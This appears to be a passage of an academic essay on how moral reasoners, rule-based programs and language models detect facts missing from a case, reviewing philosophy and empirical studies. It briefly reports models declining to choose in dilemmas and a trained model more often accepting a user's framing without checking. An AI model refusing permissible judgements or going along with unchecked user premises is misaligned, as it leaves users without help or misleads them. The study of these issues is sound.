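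This makes some sense, since a robot shouldn't treat a poor forecast as a good one. But a theory's credence is supposed to reflect how many people support it, or how confident the agent is that it is right, and a poor forecast about the blockade doesn't bear on either. Expected-value utilitarianism already accounts for doubt about the blockade through the probability that it continues. If 30 diabetics would die without the insulin, saving the insulin is better on that theory unless this probability is below 1/30. Even a poor forecast might be enough to establish that the probability is at least 1/30.

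The adjustment also favours theories that need little information. A theory that permits everything needs no facts, so a lack of facts cannot count against it. Suppose this theory starts with a weight of 0.1 and utilitarianism with 0.9. After the same adjustment, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.09, and the theory that permits everything has more than half the weight.

The effect is especially worrying when facts about harm are hard to get. Suppose utilitarianism gives an act −10 because of a danger that FROBO can't estimate well, and deontology gives it 0 because no rule mentions it. The act scores −6 with the original weights, but its score rises to about −1.3 with the adjusted ones because the danger is hard to assess.

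Szabo and Modgil themselves prove that the method can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In a second version of the example, both theories rank the left room higher. Act utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A mixed theory, which uses rules where it has them and calculates otherwise, scores them 4 and 3. The mixed theory has a reliable rule only for the right room, so its weight there rises to 0.87, and the right room gets a total of 2.61 against 2.2 for the left.

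They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in every group reverses when we combine the groups. In their example, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department at Berkeley but a lower one overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. But the comparison may count against the method. The combined figure was misleading about how departments treated women, so the separate figures were the ones to trust. By analogy, FROBO should trust the two theories, which both favor left.

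The method doesn't always favor rules. Szabo and Modgil would also reduce a rule's weight in situations that the people who wrote it didn't foresee, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned. They assume that rules take little effort to apply but acknowledge that this is contentious. They also say that their formulas aren't prescriptions for how agents ought to adjust their credences.

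The value of information suggests treating the same worry as a reason to find out more. If FROBO's forecast is poor and the choice depends on it, FROBO should first consider whether someone outside the building can tell it more about the blockade before the fire spreads. Changing the weights gives FROBO no new information and hides from its operators which fact it was missing.

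## Theories with no fixed list of relevant facts

FROBO's operators could at least have named the missing fact, because the forecast about the blockade was an input to its calculation. The missing-facts algorithm likewise needs a finite list of the facts a verdict may depend on. Some moral theories don't supply such a list, so people who follow them can ask good questions about a case but can't show that they have asked enough.

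### Ross's duties

In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross argued that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, relieving distress and showing gratitude. He called them prima facie duties, because each always counts in favour of an act but another duty may outweigh it. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, quotes Ross's example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Ross thinks breaking the promise would be right, but not because this does more good. If keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, he would keep the promise.

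Someone using a procedure based on Ross's duties can check each duty in turn. If the husband died in pain and the doctor knows it, the doctor can ask whether the comforting sentence would deceive the widow, whether it would relieve her distress, and whether he has promised her a full account. If every duty that applies supports the same choice, that choice is the verdict. If the duties conflict, the doctor has to weigh them, and Ross saw no general rules for doing so. He compared the final judgement to judging the beauty of a poem, which nobody deduces from its particular merits and faults.

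For Ross, the strength of a duty varies from case to case, which rules out a fixed table of priorities like the one in Formal Raising. He also holds that whether an act is right depends on "its whole nature", so even a finite list of duties doesn't give us a finite list of relevant facts. How much the deception counts against the doctor's sentence could depend on how directly the widow asked, how bad the pain was, how long she will go on believing the story, and other circumstances that nobody has listed.

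More facts can therefore help when Ross's duties conflict, though they couldn't help Sartre's prisoner, whose two absolute maxims forbade every answer. But at some point a follower of Ross knows everything about the doctor and the widow and still has to judge which duty is stronger, and asking for more information would then be a mistake.

### Particularism

Ross thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny this. Their central doctrine is holism about reasons: a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another and make no difference in a third.

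The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The red appearance then gives them no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh.

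Nair collects some moral examples. If I have borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but Dancy thinks I no longer have any such reason if I discover that you stole it from the library. Lying normally counts against an act, but perhaps not in a card game that is all about lying.

Particularists also distinguish several ways in which circumstances affect a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. A receptive audience allows the humour to count in favour of making the remark, an overly sombre mood makes the humour count for more, and offensiveness may stop it from counting at all. Similarly, the comfort that the doctor's sentence brings the widow might count in its favour only if she wants comfort from the doctor, and not if the comfort is meant to stop her from complaining.

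*Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes particularists as holding that we can't state in finite terms when a fact gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine. Ross held only that we can't state how they combine. A particularist procedure therefore has no complete list of questions and no rule for turning the answers into a verdict.

Someone who follows a theory with no fixed list of relevant facts can still ask about particular facts. Dancy compares an experienced moral judge to a competent speaker who knows many uses of the word "and" without having one definition that covers them all. An experienced doctor remembers cases in which a widow's wishes, a pending inquest or a child in the room made a difference, and can ask about each of these in a new case. They might matter again, but the earlier cases don't show that they must.

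### The premise that nothing else matters

A particularist who infers "the doctor is acting wrongly" from "the doctor is lying" needs the extra premise that nothing else about the case matters. Richard Holton includes this premise in moral principles: if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "that's it" means that, given the facts, no other moral principle supersedes the one about lying.

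Suppose the doctor has answered all hundred questions on a questionnaire. The resulting verdict is correct only if no further fact would change it, and the questionnaire can't establish that. If someone thinks of such a fact and adds a question about it, the longer questionnaire has the same problem. The new question may also require others, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out, exceptions to principles often have exceptions of their own.

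Ending the questionnaire with "Does anything else matter?" would not help. To answer, the doctor would already have to know which facts are morally relevant, and the questionnaire was meant to settle that.

Garrett Cullity discusses a similar difficulty in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002). The fact that I would enjoy something is usually a reason to do it, but not if the enjoyment is sadistic. Excluding sadism isn't enough, because people also enjoy malice that isn't sadistic, the sight of harm they don't wish for, and destruction that hurts nobody. The only short way to exclude all of these seems to be to use an evaluative word, as in "innocuous enjoyment". The list of conditions is then complete, but one of them calls for a moral judgement. The person deciding still has to answer much of the original question, as Brandt's Frenchman does when told to use the extra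 gas if that would do the most good.

Gomes (2007) objects in *Princípios Morais, Argumentação e Particularismo* that Holton's premise involves a vicious circle. The premise would be circular if we could show that nothing supersedes the ban on lying only by first showing that this lie is wrong.

Most philosophers on both sides accept that two cases can't differ morally without differing in some other respect. If they're right, a full enough description settles the verdict, so there is a function *T* from full descriptions to verdicts, as the missing-facts test requires. But each description would have to include everything that could matter, and the function would be a huge list of cases, full of irrelevant detail. Nobody could write it down or search it for the facts that change the verdict.

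### The generalist reply

Generalists, who think that morality does depend on principles, have two main replies to the argument from holism. The first, from Brad Hooker and several others, is that particularists state reasons too briefly. They think the circumstances that enable or defeat a reason are parts of a larger reason. The full reason against the doctor's sentence is that it is a lie to someone who hasn't asked to be spared the details, isn't playing a game, and so on. This larger reason might count the same way wherever it occurs, but it might be so specific that it hardly ever occurs more than once.

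Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that a fact's relevance varies, but argue that it may vary according to principles. For example, Kant arguably thought that happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative. Relevance also varies according to a principle in the toy theory T3, where the aim of hiding a mistake can count against a lie but never against a sincere statement. T3 nevertheless depends on only three facts.

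McKeever and Ridge also argue that the list of relevant facts must be finite. People with practical wisdom reliably reach correct verdicts in situations they have never met before. McKeever and Ridge claim this would be impossible unless only finitely many considerations could be reasons, and only finitely many circumstances could enable or defeat those reasons in regular ways. Some critics reply that this overestimates practical wisdom, because even wise people may fail in an entirely new situation.

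The point about T3 seems to defeat any quick argument that holism makes the list of relevant facts endless. McKeever and Ridge infer that a finite list exists from the success of wise people, who may not be able to state it. But a procedure can't use the list until someone has written it down and has good reason to think it complete. Until then, a generalist doctor who has run out of questions has no better grounds than a particularist one for saying that nothing is missing.

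### Verdicts that a new fact can withdraw

A procedure can also give a verdict now and withdraw it if a new fact turns up. John Horty uses default logic to model moral reasoning in this way, and Nair explains the details. A default "A → B" lets us conclude B once we have established A, unless something overrides the default. A theory consists of the known facts, a set of defaults, and an ordering of the defaults by strength.

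For the doctor, let *b* again mean that the doctor believes the statement is false. Let *s* mean that the widow has asked to be spared the details, and *q* that she needs the truth for an inquest. We can use three defaults, from weakest to strongest:

- $\delta_1$: *b* → forbidden
- $\delta_2$: *s* → permitted
- $\delta_3$: *b* and *q* → forbidden

A default is triggered if its condition follows from the known facts and the conclusions already accepted. It is conflicted if its conclusion contradicts those facts and conclusions, and defeated if a stronger triggered default has the opposite conclusion. The program searches for a stable set of defaults. A set is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are triggered, not conflicted and not defeated when we accept the set's conclusions.

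| Known facts | Triggered | Defeated | Stable set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | $\delta_1$ | none | {$\delta_1$} | forbidden |
| *b*, *s* | $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ | $\delta_1$ | {$\delta_2$} | permitted |
| *b*, *s*, *q* | $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$, $\delta_3$ | $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ | {$\delta_3$} | forbidden |

"That's it" then means precisely that no triggered default in the program overrides the conclusion. This isn't circular, because the program can check for such a default without knowing the verdict in advance. But the check covers only the defaults that somebody has written. None of the three defaults covers surgery, for example, though perhaps the doctor may lie to the widow for one more day if she is about to have heart surgery.

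Like the closed-world programs, the logic treats a condition as unmet until the facts establish it, so it doesn't generate questions about *s* or *q*, though this would be easy to add. If *b* is known and *s* and *q* are left open, the missing-facts algorithm returns {*s*, *q*}, and the program could report "forbidden, unless she asked to be spared the details and doesn't need the truth for an inquest". That report includes every open fact that matters under these three defaults, but other facts may be morally relevant.

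Horty's framework can also represent a fact that cancels a reason instead of outweighing it, by marking a default as "Out". The distinction affects which questions are worth asking. We may need to know how serious the lie is if the widow's request only outweighs the ban on lying, but not if the request cancels the ban.

The ordering can depend on facts as well. Nair imagines a parent choosing between a cheap school and one that offers a better education. By default cost matters more, so the parent should choose the cheap school. Adding the fact that the parent has promised their partner to put education first triggers a default that reverses the ordering, and there are now two stable sets, one for each school. To resolve this, the program needs a further default that ranks the promise above the original view about cost, rather than more facts about the schools.

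Adding defaults can also make the verdict worse. In another of Nair's examples, someone has promised to drive John to an embassy and then to the airport, and to drive Mary to a different airport. They have time for only two of the three trips, and John has no use for one of his without the other. With one default for each promise, driving only Mary is acceptable. If a careful user also enters each of John's trips as a separate reason, the logic requires a driver who takes Mary to make one of John's trips as well, even though it would not help him.

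Default logic shows that reasons can vary with context in a systematic way, so particularists can't prove their case just by collecting examples of such variation. But Nair thinks default logic doesn't refute particularism. A particularist can treat the defaults as a record of what would count as a reason in which conditions, and deny that any moral principle underlies them.

### Asking what a virtuous person would do

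Virtue ethics evaluates an act by whether a virtuous person would do it. Applying this test requires a description of the case and some knowledge of virtuous people. In one version, an act is right if its motives are good, so the doctor's aim is one of the missing facts. In others, whether an act is right depends on which traits help people flourish, or on what each virtue aims at.

John McDowell, whose work influenced the particularists, thinks that virtuous people know what to do because they see situations in a distinctive way, not because they apply universal principles. If he is right, we can't get from them a fixed list of questions that covers every case. We can still ask what a kind and honest doctor would want to find out before speaking to the widow, and a real doctor like that could probably tell us. But the doctor's list would be for this widow, and it might leave out something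 that mattered for the next one.

Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, proposes a way to build virtue ethics into a program and compares it with rule-based and consequentialist programs. The example is Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each animal can work or play. In winter, an animal that worked has more food than it needs, and can either feast on the surplus or give it to one that played, which will otherwise starve.

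Bench-Capon represents virtues as preferences between needs from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. Food is at level 1 (the most basic), communal feasting at level 3, and solitary play at level 5. Putting one's own less basic need above someone else's more basic need is selfish, and the opposite preference is altruistic. The program constructs arguments for and against each action and uses these preferences to decide which arguments prevail.

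In summer, the program chooses work, because playing is imprudent if nobody will share food later and selfish if it relies on somebody else giving up a feast. In winter, an ant that knows only that the grasshopper is starving should give it food. But if the grasshopper has been idle all summer, justice is a reason to refuse, though a tolerant ant might give it another chance. If the two had agreed to take turns working, refusing would break a promise. The ant therefore needs to know why the grasshopper has no food. Bench-Capon finds that a consequentialist ant needs this fact because feeding idlers encourages idleness, and a rule-following ant needs it because the rule against playing may have exceptions.

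Designers can't anticipate every such fact. Bench-Capon says that foreseeing all the exceptions to a rule is as impossible as foreseeing all the consequences of an action. He notes that lawmakers therefore use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and let the courts interpret them. To show what happens when designers miss a fact, he gives the grasshopper a gun that wasn't in the model.

| Program | How it chooses | What the ant does | Bench-Capon's assessment |
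|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | searches a diagram of possible states for the best outcome | refuses and dies | the wrong act, though perhaps excusable |
| Rule-based | considers only the actions that the rules allow | refuses and dies | the right act, which makes the ant a martyr |
| Virtue-based | weighs arguments by its preferences between needs | can accept the threat as a new argument and hand over the food | reasonable; calling the bluff would be foolish but not unethical |

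He concludes that rules suit small, well-defined systems, consequentialism suits larger but still well-defined ones, and virtue ethics suits situations that designers can't fully describe in advance. In another example, a chess program settles for a safe draw although its team needs a win. A teammate could supply this decisive fact, which isn't on the board, as an argument.

Letting other agents add facts is an advantage, but it has little to do with virtue, since a consequentialist program could also update its diagram when it learns about the gun. The virtue-based ant doesn't ask whether the grasshopper is armed, either. It waits for someone to mention it, and then has to decide whether to believe them. Its stock of facts can grow, but its list of values is as fixed as any list of rules. Bench-Capon compares the three programs by reasoning through the fable, and doesn't run them against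 each other.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, present a program that learns a virtue by observing others. It follows Linda Zagzebski's theory that we identify moral exemplars through admiration:

1. The learner admires another agent's action if the action pleases it and it believes that the action's total utility is positive.
2. An agent whose actions it admires often enough becomes an exemplar.
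3. The learner looks for the exemplar's traits. A trait pairs a type of situation with a type of action, and the learner finds it by generalizing from several occasions.
4. The learner then performs that action whenever it is in that type of situation.

In their simulation, a seller accurately describes one item as new and another as old. The learner, which already treats the seller as an exemplar, acquires a form of honesty and answers accurately when someone asks about another item. The computation takes 3.6 seconds.

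This account of virtue relies on consequences in two ways. The learner needs them to admire anyone, and the trait it learns is to state what it believes if it also believes that doing so has positive utility. A doctor with this trait would have to ask whether the truth would do the widow more good than harm. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave open where the utilities come from and don't yet deal with uncertainty.

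The method also generalizes too easily. It derives honesty towards everyone from honesty towards Jack and honesty towards Jill. Suppose a program learns from a record of a good doctor telling two widows the truth, and the record omits that both had asked for it. The program will learn to tell every widow the truth, including one who has asked to be spared it. Part of the doctor's virtue was finding out what each widow wanted, and the program could learn this only if the record counted asking them as one of the doctor's actions.

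### When to stop asking

People still have to act when they can't show that they have every relevant fact. They need a rule for when to stop asking questions, and with any such rule they risk missing a relevant fact.

A theory with no fixed list of relevant facts can limit an inquiry by excluding whole classes of reasons in advance. Nair discusses Joseph Raz's example of Colin, who is deciding whether to send his son to a private school and has promised his wife to consider only the boy's interests. Colin therefore doesn't have to find out how his choice would affect support for public education. The promise makes his inquiry much shorter, but it also means he won't find out if his choice would seriously affect other children. A hospital similarly excludes reasons when it tells its doctors to consider only the patient's family.

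Bench-Capon endorses Richard Hare's early view that moral rules preserve the results of earlier reasoning, so we needn't repeat it each time. When a situation is unfamiliar or critical, we should reason from first principles if there is time. This approach fails when a situation only looks familiar. For example, a doctor who has comforted fifty widows with the same sentence may say it again without noticing that this widow is holding a letter from the coroner.

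Consequentialist programs usually limit their search by ignoring unlikely branches of the future. A program that plans a car's route may assume that oncoming drivers will stay on their own side of the road. It then has no plan for a driver who swerves across to avoid a child. Calculating the value of information is a more careful way to decide whether to keep searching, but it only covers questions that somebody has thought of.

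Particularists can stop when a good judge has no more questions, which makes the inquiry hard for others to check. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Ethics without Principles* compares two people who are predictable for different reasons. Gerry accepts a set of principles, and Patty reliably assesses the reasons in each case. Dancy thinks we can rely on people like Patty without giving them principles, much as we rely on people to act sensibly. That may be true of their verdicts, but if Patty doesn't ask about the inquest, we can't tell whether she overlooked it or judged it irrelevant. If Gerry forgets to ask, we can point to the question on his list.

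With default logic, the doctor can stop asking questions as soon as there is a provisional verdict and revise it later. This suits acts that can be corrected. A doctor who says little today can tell the widow everything tomorrow, but can't take back a painful detail she had asked not to hear. So if the doctor may not have asked enough, it is often better to say less at first. The drawback is delay, which matters a great deal if the inquest is this afternoon.

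## Do people and language models ask for the missing facts?

Real doctors seldom have a written list of facts to check before they speak, and neither do the people who later judge them, but they may still ask good questions. Psychologists have studied what people want to know before they blame someone, and computer scientists have tested whether language models can name what a description leaves out.

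### Questions before blame

Suppose we learn only that the widow has a false belief about how her husband died, and we wonder whether to blame the doctor. Guglielmo and Malle (2017), in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, studied which information people look for in such a case. They started from the Path Model of Blame, which predicts a fixed order: people first look for a cause, then ask whether the agent acted intentionally and, if so, for what reasons. A closely related model in Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) adds two questions for unintentional events: whether the agent should have prevented the event, and whether the agent could have.

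| Question | When it comes up | In the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent cause the event? | always | Did the widow get the false belief from the doctor? |
| Was it intentional? | if the agent caused it | Did the doctor mean to mislead her? |
| What were the reasons? | if it was intentional | Was it to comfort her or to hide a mistake? |
| Should the agent have prevented it? | if it was unintentional | Was it the doctor's job to read the chart first? |
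| Could the agent have prevented it? | if it was unintentional | Was the chart available? |

No case raises more than four of the five questions. Malle and colleagues point out that part of the order follows from logic. Intention is irrelevant if no agent caused the event, and people can't assess the reasons for an intentional act before deciding that it was intentional. A follower of T3, the toy theory that permits some lies, similarly saves effort by asking whether the doctor lied before asking about the aim.

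None of the questions is about *c*, whether misleading the widow had the best available consequences, unless the doctor gives that as a reason. The list is therefore closer to what double effect needs than to what a utilitarian needs. But blame is only one kind of moral judgement, and *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) argues that judgements of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character weigh mental states and outcomes differently. The same person might want to know the doctor's aim when deciding whom to blame, but care less about it when deciding whether other doctors may say the same thing.

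*Moral judgment as information processing*, a review by Guglielmo, reports that evidence from his work with Malle supports the prediction that people actively look for information about causes and mental states. In Mark Alicke's contrasting model, a sufficiently bad event might provoke blame immediately, and people would then rarely look for more information about mental states unless they had to justify their blame to someone. According to the review, the timing of people's judgements could decide between such models, since they disagree about which judgement comes first.

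People may ask questions after they have already reached a verdict. Someone who has blamed the doctor may still ask why he lied, hoping for an answer that supports the verdict. To find out whether a question is a genuine request for missing facts, an experimenter would have to supply different answers and see whether the verdict changes.

People also skip questions. Malle and colleagues' model allows for default values, omitted steps and motivated reasoning. The people who assumed that Hank threw the switch to save the five were probably using a default of this kind. According to the theory that Varshney formalises, people who supply a missing victim are probably doing the same.

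### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

A doctor may hesitate because he doesn't know whether the widow has asked to be spared the details. Another may know all the relevant facts about her and still not know whether kindness outweighs honesty. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, calls the first kind of doubt empirical uncertainty and the second normative uncertainty. His example of the first is a truck driver who doesn't know whether anyone is standing in front of the truck. His example of the second is a restaurant guest who knows how the animal lived and died but not whether animals have a moral status that makes it wrong to treat them as livestock.

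A missing-facts report helps only with the first kind of doubt. The guest could learn any number of further facts about the steak without getting closer to an answer. So it matters whether ordinary people, not just philosophers, distinguish the two kinds.

In *Uncertain Facts or Uncertain Values?*, Theisen and Germar (2024) tested whether people separate doubt about facts from doubt about values. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many answers, and found two that closely match the philosophers' distinction. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people act on the distinction. Both doubts can arise in one case, and a doctor who can't decide between kindness and honesty might find it more comfortable to order another report than to admit that the difficulty is moral.

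In a study with James Andow, Theisen also found that lay people didn't treat ignorance of moral truths as an excuse. By contrast, he says philosophers and others widely accept that uncertainty about the facts affects what someone ought to do. For example, if the driver doesn't know whether people are in the way, it is wrong to move the truck even if the road happens to be clear. People who think like this may accept "I don't know yet whether she wants the details" as a good reason for the doctor to wait, but be less willing to accept "I don't know yet whether kind lies are wrong".

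### A program that learns what to ask

In the earlier programs, somebody had to list the possible facts in advance. A language model doesn't need such a list because it can write questions about anything in ordinary words. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022), by Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues, describes an early system that writes such questions about moral cases.

The system adds a questioner to Delphi, a language model that judges everyday situations. Delphi was trained on 1.7 million examples of what people generally find acceptable or unacceptable. The questioner generates a question from a short description of the situation, and the user's answer becomes extra context for the judgement.

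Pyatkin and colleagues measure how useful a question is by defeasibility, meaning how far added context can weaken or strengthen the first judgement. During training, the questioner gets a higher reward for a question whose possible answers would change the judgement more. This resembles the missing-facts algorithm, which lists a fact if changing it flips the verdict, but an answer can change a judgement a lot without flipping it.

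To see the difference, suppose the description says that the doctor lied. A model estimates how likely people are to call the lie wrong, and returns "wrong" if the estimate is above 0.5. These numbers are invented:

| Question | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Size of change | Does the verdict flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the aim to hide a mistake? | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | no |
| Had the widow asked to be spared the details? | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | yes |
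| Was the doctor wearing a white coat? | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | no |

Rewarding questions by the size of the change favours the question about the mistake, although the lie counts as wrong however that question is answered. Testing one question at a time for flipped verdicts would select only the question about the widow's wishes. Both methods correctly exclude the coat.

The graded reward has some merit, because a user may want to know how wrong an act was. Whether the doctor was hiding a mistake greatly affects how wrong the lie was, even if it was wrong in any case. But the reward doesn't specify when to stop asking questions. A procedure that looks for changes in the verdict stops when no open fact could change it, whereas some further question would nearly always move an estimate slightly.

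Pyatkin and colleagues report that the first two questions generally capture the most important missing context. They also published a dataset of more than 30,000 clarification questions relevant to Delphi's judgements, which reflect a broad popular sense of right and wrong rather than a particular theory. If Delphi's judgement of the lie would be the same whether or not the widow needed the truth for an inquest, the questioner would get no reward for asking about the inquest. A system trained this way can therefore find gaps in a description but not in the moral outlook that supplies its reward.

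### Can models name missing facts when asked?

Most tests of moral reasoning in language models check only the verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argued that a model that always gives a verdict can do well on such tests but still fail in real cases, where it may need to gather information first. They tested five skills separately: naming the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and naming further information that might be relevant.

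Their first experiment used 12 short cases from published collections, including the story of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his wife. Six language models answered questions about every case, and 22 lay people answered questions about three cases each. For each case, the researchers picked the best of the four to six human answers. Then 590 raters compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each skill. This was a harder test for the models than a comparison with average human answers.

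The second experiment had 586 raters and 12 new cases, which the models couldn't have seen in training. The researchers started with 351 unpublished stories and chose 30. They had GPT-4o, one of the six models, rewrite these to remove morally loaded words and place the relevant features among irrelevant details. A moral philosopher selected the final 12. This time professional philosophers answered the questions too.

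In one of the new cases, a terminally ill woman asks for her life support to be switched off, and her grandson, who has power of attorney, must decide. The description also includes her blue hair, the white walls and the cold weather. Someone answering well would ask whether she is in a fit state to make the request, and wouldn't ask about her hair. In another case, a woman must decide whether to keep her sister on a breathing machine. The sister left no instructions, so nobody can simply look up what she would have wanted, though it is relevant.

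This table compares the models with lay people and includes only statistically significant differences:

| Skill | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| naming relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 worse |
| weighting them | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash worse |
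| giving reasons | GPT-4o better | none |
| reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 better | none |
| naming further relevant information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash better | Gemini 1.5 Flash better |

On further information, four of the six models did better than lay people in the first experiment, but not by much. Kilov and colleagues estimated a score $\beta$ for each model, with lay people at zero. The probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

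$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}.$$

DeepSeek V3 had the highest score, 0.22, which corresponds to a preference of about 55%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.16, which corresponds to 54%.

In the second experiment, only Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than lay people on this skill, and that result could be due to chance. The researchers compared each of six models, and the philosophers, with lay people on five skills. That makes 35 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant even if there were no real differences.

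The philosophers did no better than lay people on any skill, including this one. Training in ethics may help less with ordinary dilemmas than philosophers think. But the lay answers were again the best of several, only nine philosophers contributed answers, and the raters weren't experts, so they may not have valued what a philosopher would.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was also worse than lay people at naming the relevant features of the same cases. The combination is odd, because someone who doesn't see which stated facts matter should have trouble saying which unstated ones do. The two skills may be separate, though Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the experiments to test how the skills are related. Raters may also have liked long or fluent lists of questions, and the researchers mention style as a possible influence on the ratings in general. The raters chose the answer that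 better identified information that "might have been relevant", and nobody checked whether learning it would have changed the respondent's conclusion.

Removing loaded words probably also affects whether readers and models ask for missing facts. In one of the new cases, a girl in a shop puts a pack of gum in her pocket and her family leaves without paying for it. If the story used the verb "steal", a reader would know roughly what she intended, just as "lies" supplies *b* in the doctor's case. Without it, a careful reader might ask how old she was and whether she forgot about the gum. When a test uses loaded verbs, they supply such facts, so the model doesn't need to ask for them.

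### Verdict first, questions afterwards

These experiments tested whether a model can name missing facts when asked. Instructions given in advance required every model to recommend an action and then state what other information would be relevant. With a missing-facts report, by contrast, the verdict comes only once the facts are in. A model could therefore perform perfectly on the fifth skill without ever withholding a verdict.

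Newer models have replaced all six, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Repeating the experiment with current models would not remove the limitation of the instructions.

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) comes closer to showing what models do when they aren't asked which facts are missing. Neuman and colleagues gave five classic dilemmas to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. When describing how they handle moral questions, the models typically mentioned that incomplete facts can change a judgement. They also began many answers by warning that context might matter. These warnings often delayed a choice but rarely prevented one when the prompt required it. In the Heinz case, all eight models approved of the theft.

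Only Mistral Medium 3.1 kept declining to choose in some cases, including both versions of the trolley problem. It explained the alternatives but wouldn't make a personal decision, and no further fact about the trolley would have helped. This wasn't a request for information, so counting every refusal as caution about missing facts would misclassify it.

Neuman and colleagues also noticed that models often ended by asking what the user thought or whether the answer had left out some consideration. These questions may occasionally prompt a user to mention something important. But as requests for missing facts, they are no better than a questionnaire that ends with "Does anything else matter?", because they don't ask for any particular fact.

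The classic dilemmas aren't well suited to testing requests for information. The Heinz story, for example, stipulates that the drug will work and that Heinz has tried every lawful alternative. Neuman and colleagues suggest varying such details, such as the chance that the drug works or whether the theft would harm other patients. A test could also leave them out. If the story didn't say whether anyone else needed the drug, a model that approved of the theft without asking would have overlooked a fact that many theories treat as decisive.

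### What tests reward

Developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure, so it matters whether a benchmark gives credit for noticing that facts are missing. *MOREBENCH* (2025) gives some credit for this. It has 1,000 moral scenarios, and experts wrote separate criteria for good reasoning in each, 23,018 in total. They weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically damaging). About 39% of the criteria concern identification, which means recognising the relevant moral considerations and the underlying assumptions.

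In one scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care. A model might assume that the food is merely unpleasant and that the guest has no allergy. If the scenario's criteria include that assumption, the model earns points for stating it. A model that does so would be much like a program that discloses its defaults.

The benchmark also doesn't favor one conclusion over the other. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. But the scenarios offer two actions by default, and the main results come from the model's intermediate reasoning rather than its final answer. A model could earn points for noticing an assumption in its reasoning and then give the user a recommendation that never mentions it.

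Other tests don't allow the model to ask for more information. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) uses a prompt that permits only two verdicts, "Morally Acceptable" and "Morally Unacceptable". The model must also explain its verdict in one sentence that begins by naming deontology or utilitarianism as its perspective. The researchers discard replies that don't follow this format, so the results would exclude a reply that asked what the narrator knew.

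The format suits their purpose. They developed a way to adjust a model's internal activity so that it reasons from either a utilitarian or a deontological perspective, and a fixed opening phrase makes it easy to measure whether the adjustment worked. They could therefore make a model lean towards either view on demand, but the output format didn't let it ask for missing facts.

The cases had already lost some details. They come from an online forum where people describe their conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. Because the posts are long, Yuan and colleagues had another language model summarise them, keeping the essential details. But which details are essential depends on the moral theory. A summary that omits the effects on a neighbour may be adequate for someone who applies a ban on lying but useless to a utilitarian. Yuan and colleagues also took examples from ETHICS, a widely used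 benchmark, and they mention a similar criticism of it, that some of its prompts may not give people enough context to label them reliably.

### Training models to be decisive

Training can also discourage requests for information. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small 4B version of Gemma-4 to argue about dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and judged them against each other, and the winning arguments earned a higher reward. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also make the model judge better.

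The model became more decisive after training. On ambiguous cases, reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% after. The share of indirect, hedging replies to people seeking advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But the share of replies that accepted the user's framing of a situation rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, and the model's accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

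De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for giving verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to use is the one in the prompt. If that's right, such training teaches a model to fill gaps with whatever the user implies. A doctor who asks "I reassured a widow about her husband's death, was that all right?" implies that the reassurance was true, and the training gives the model little incentive to check.

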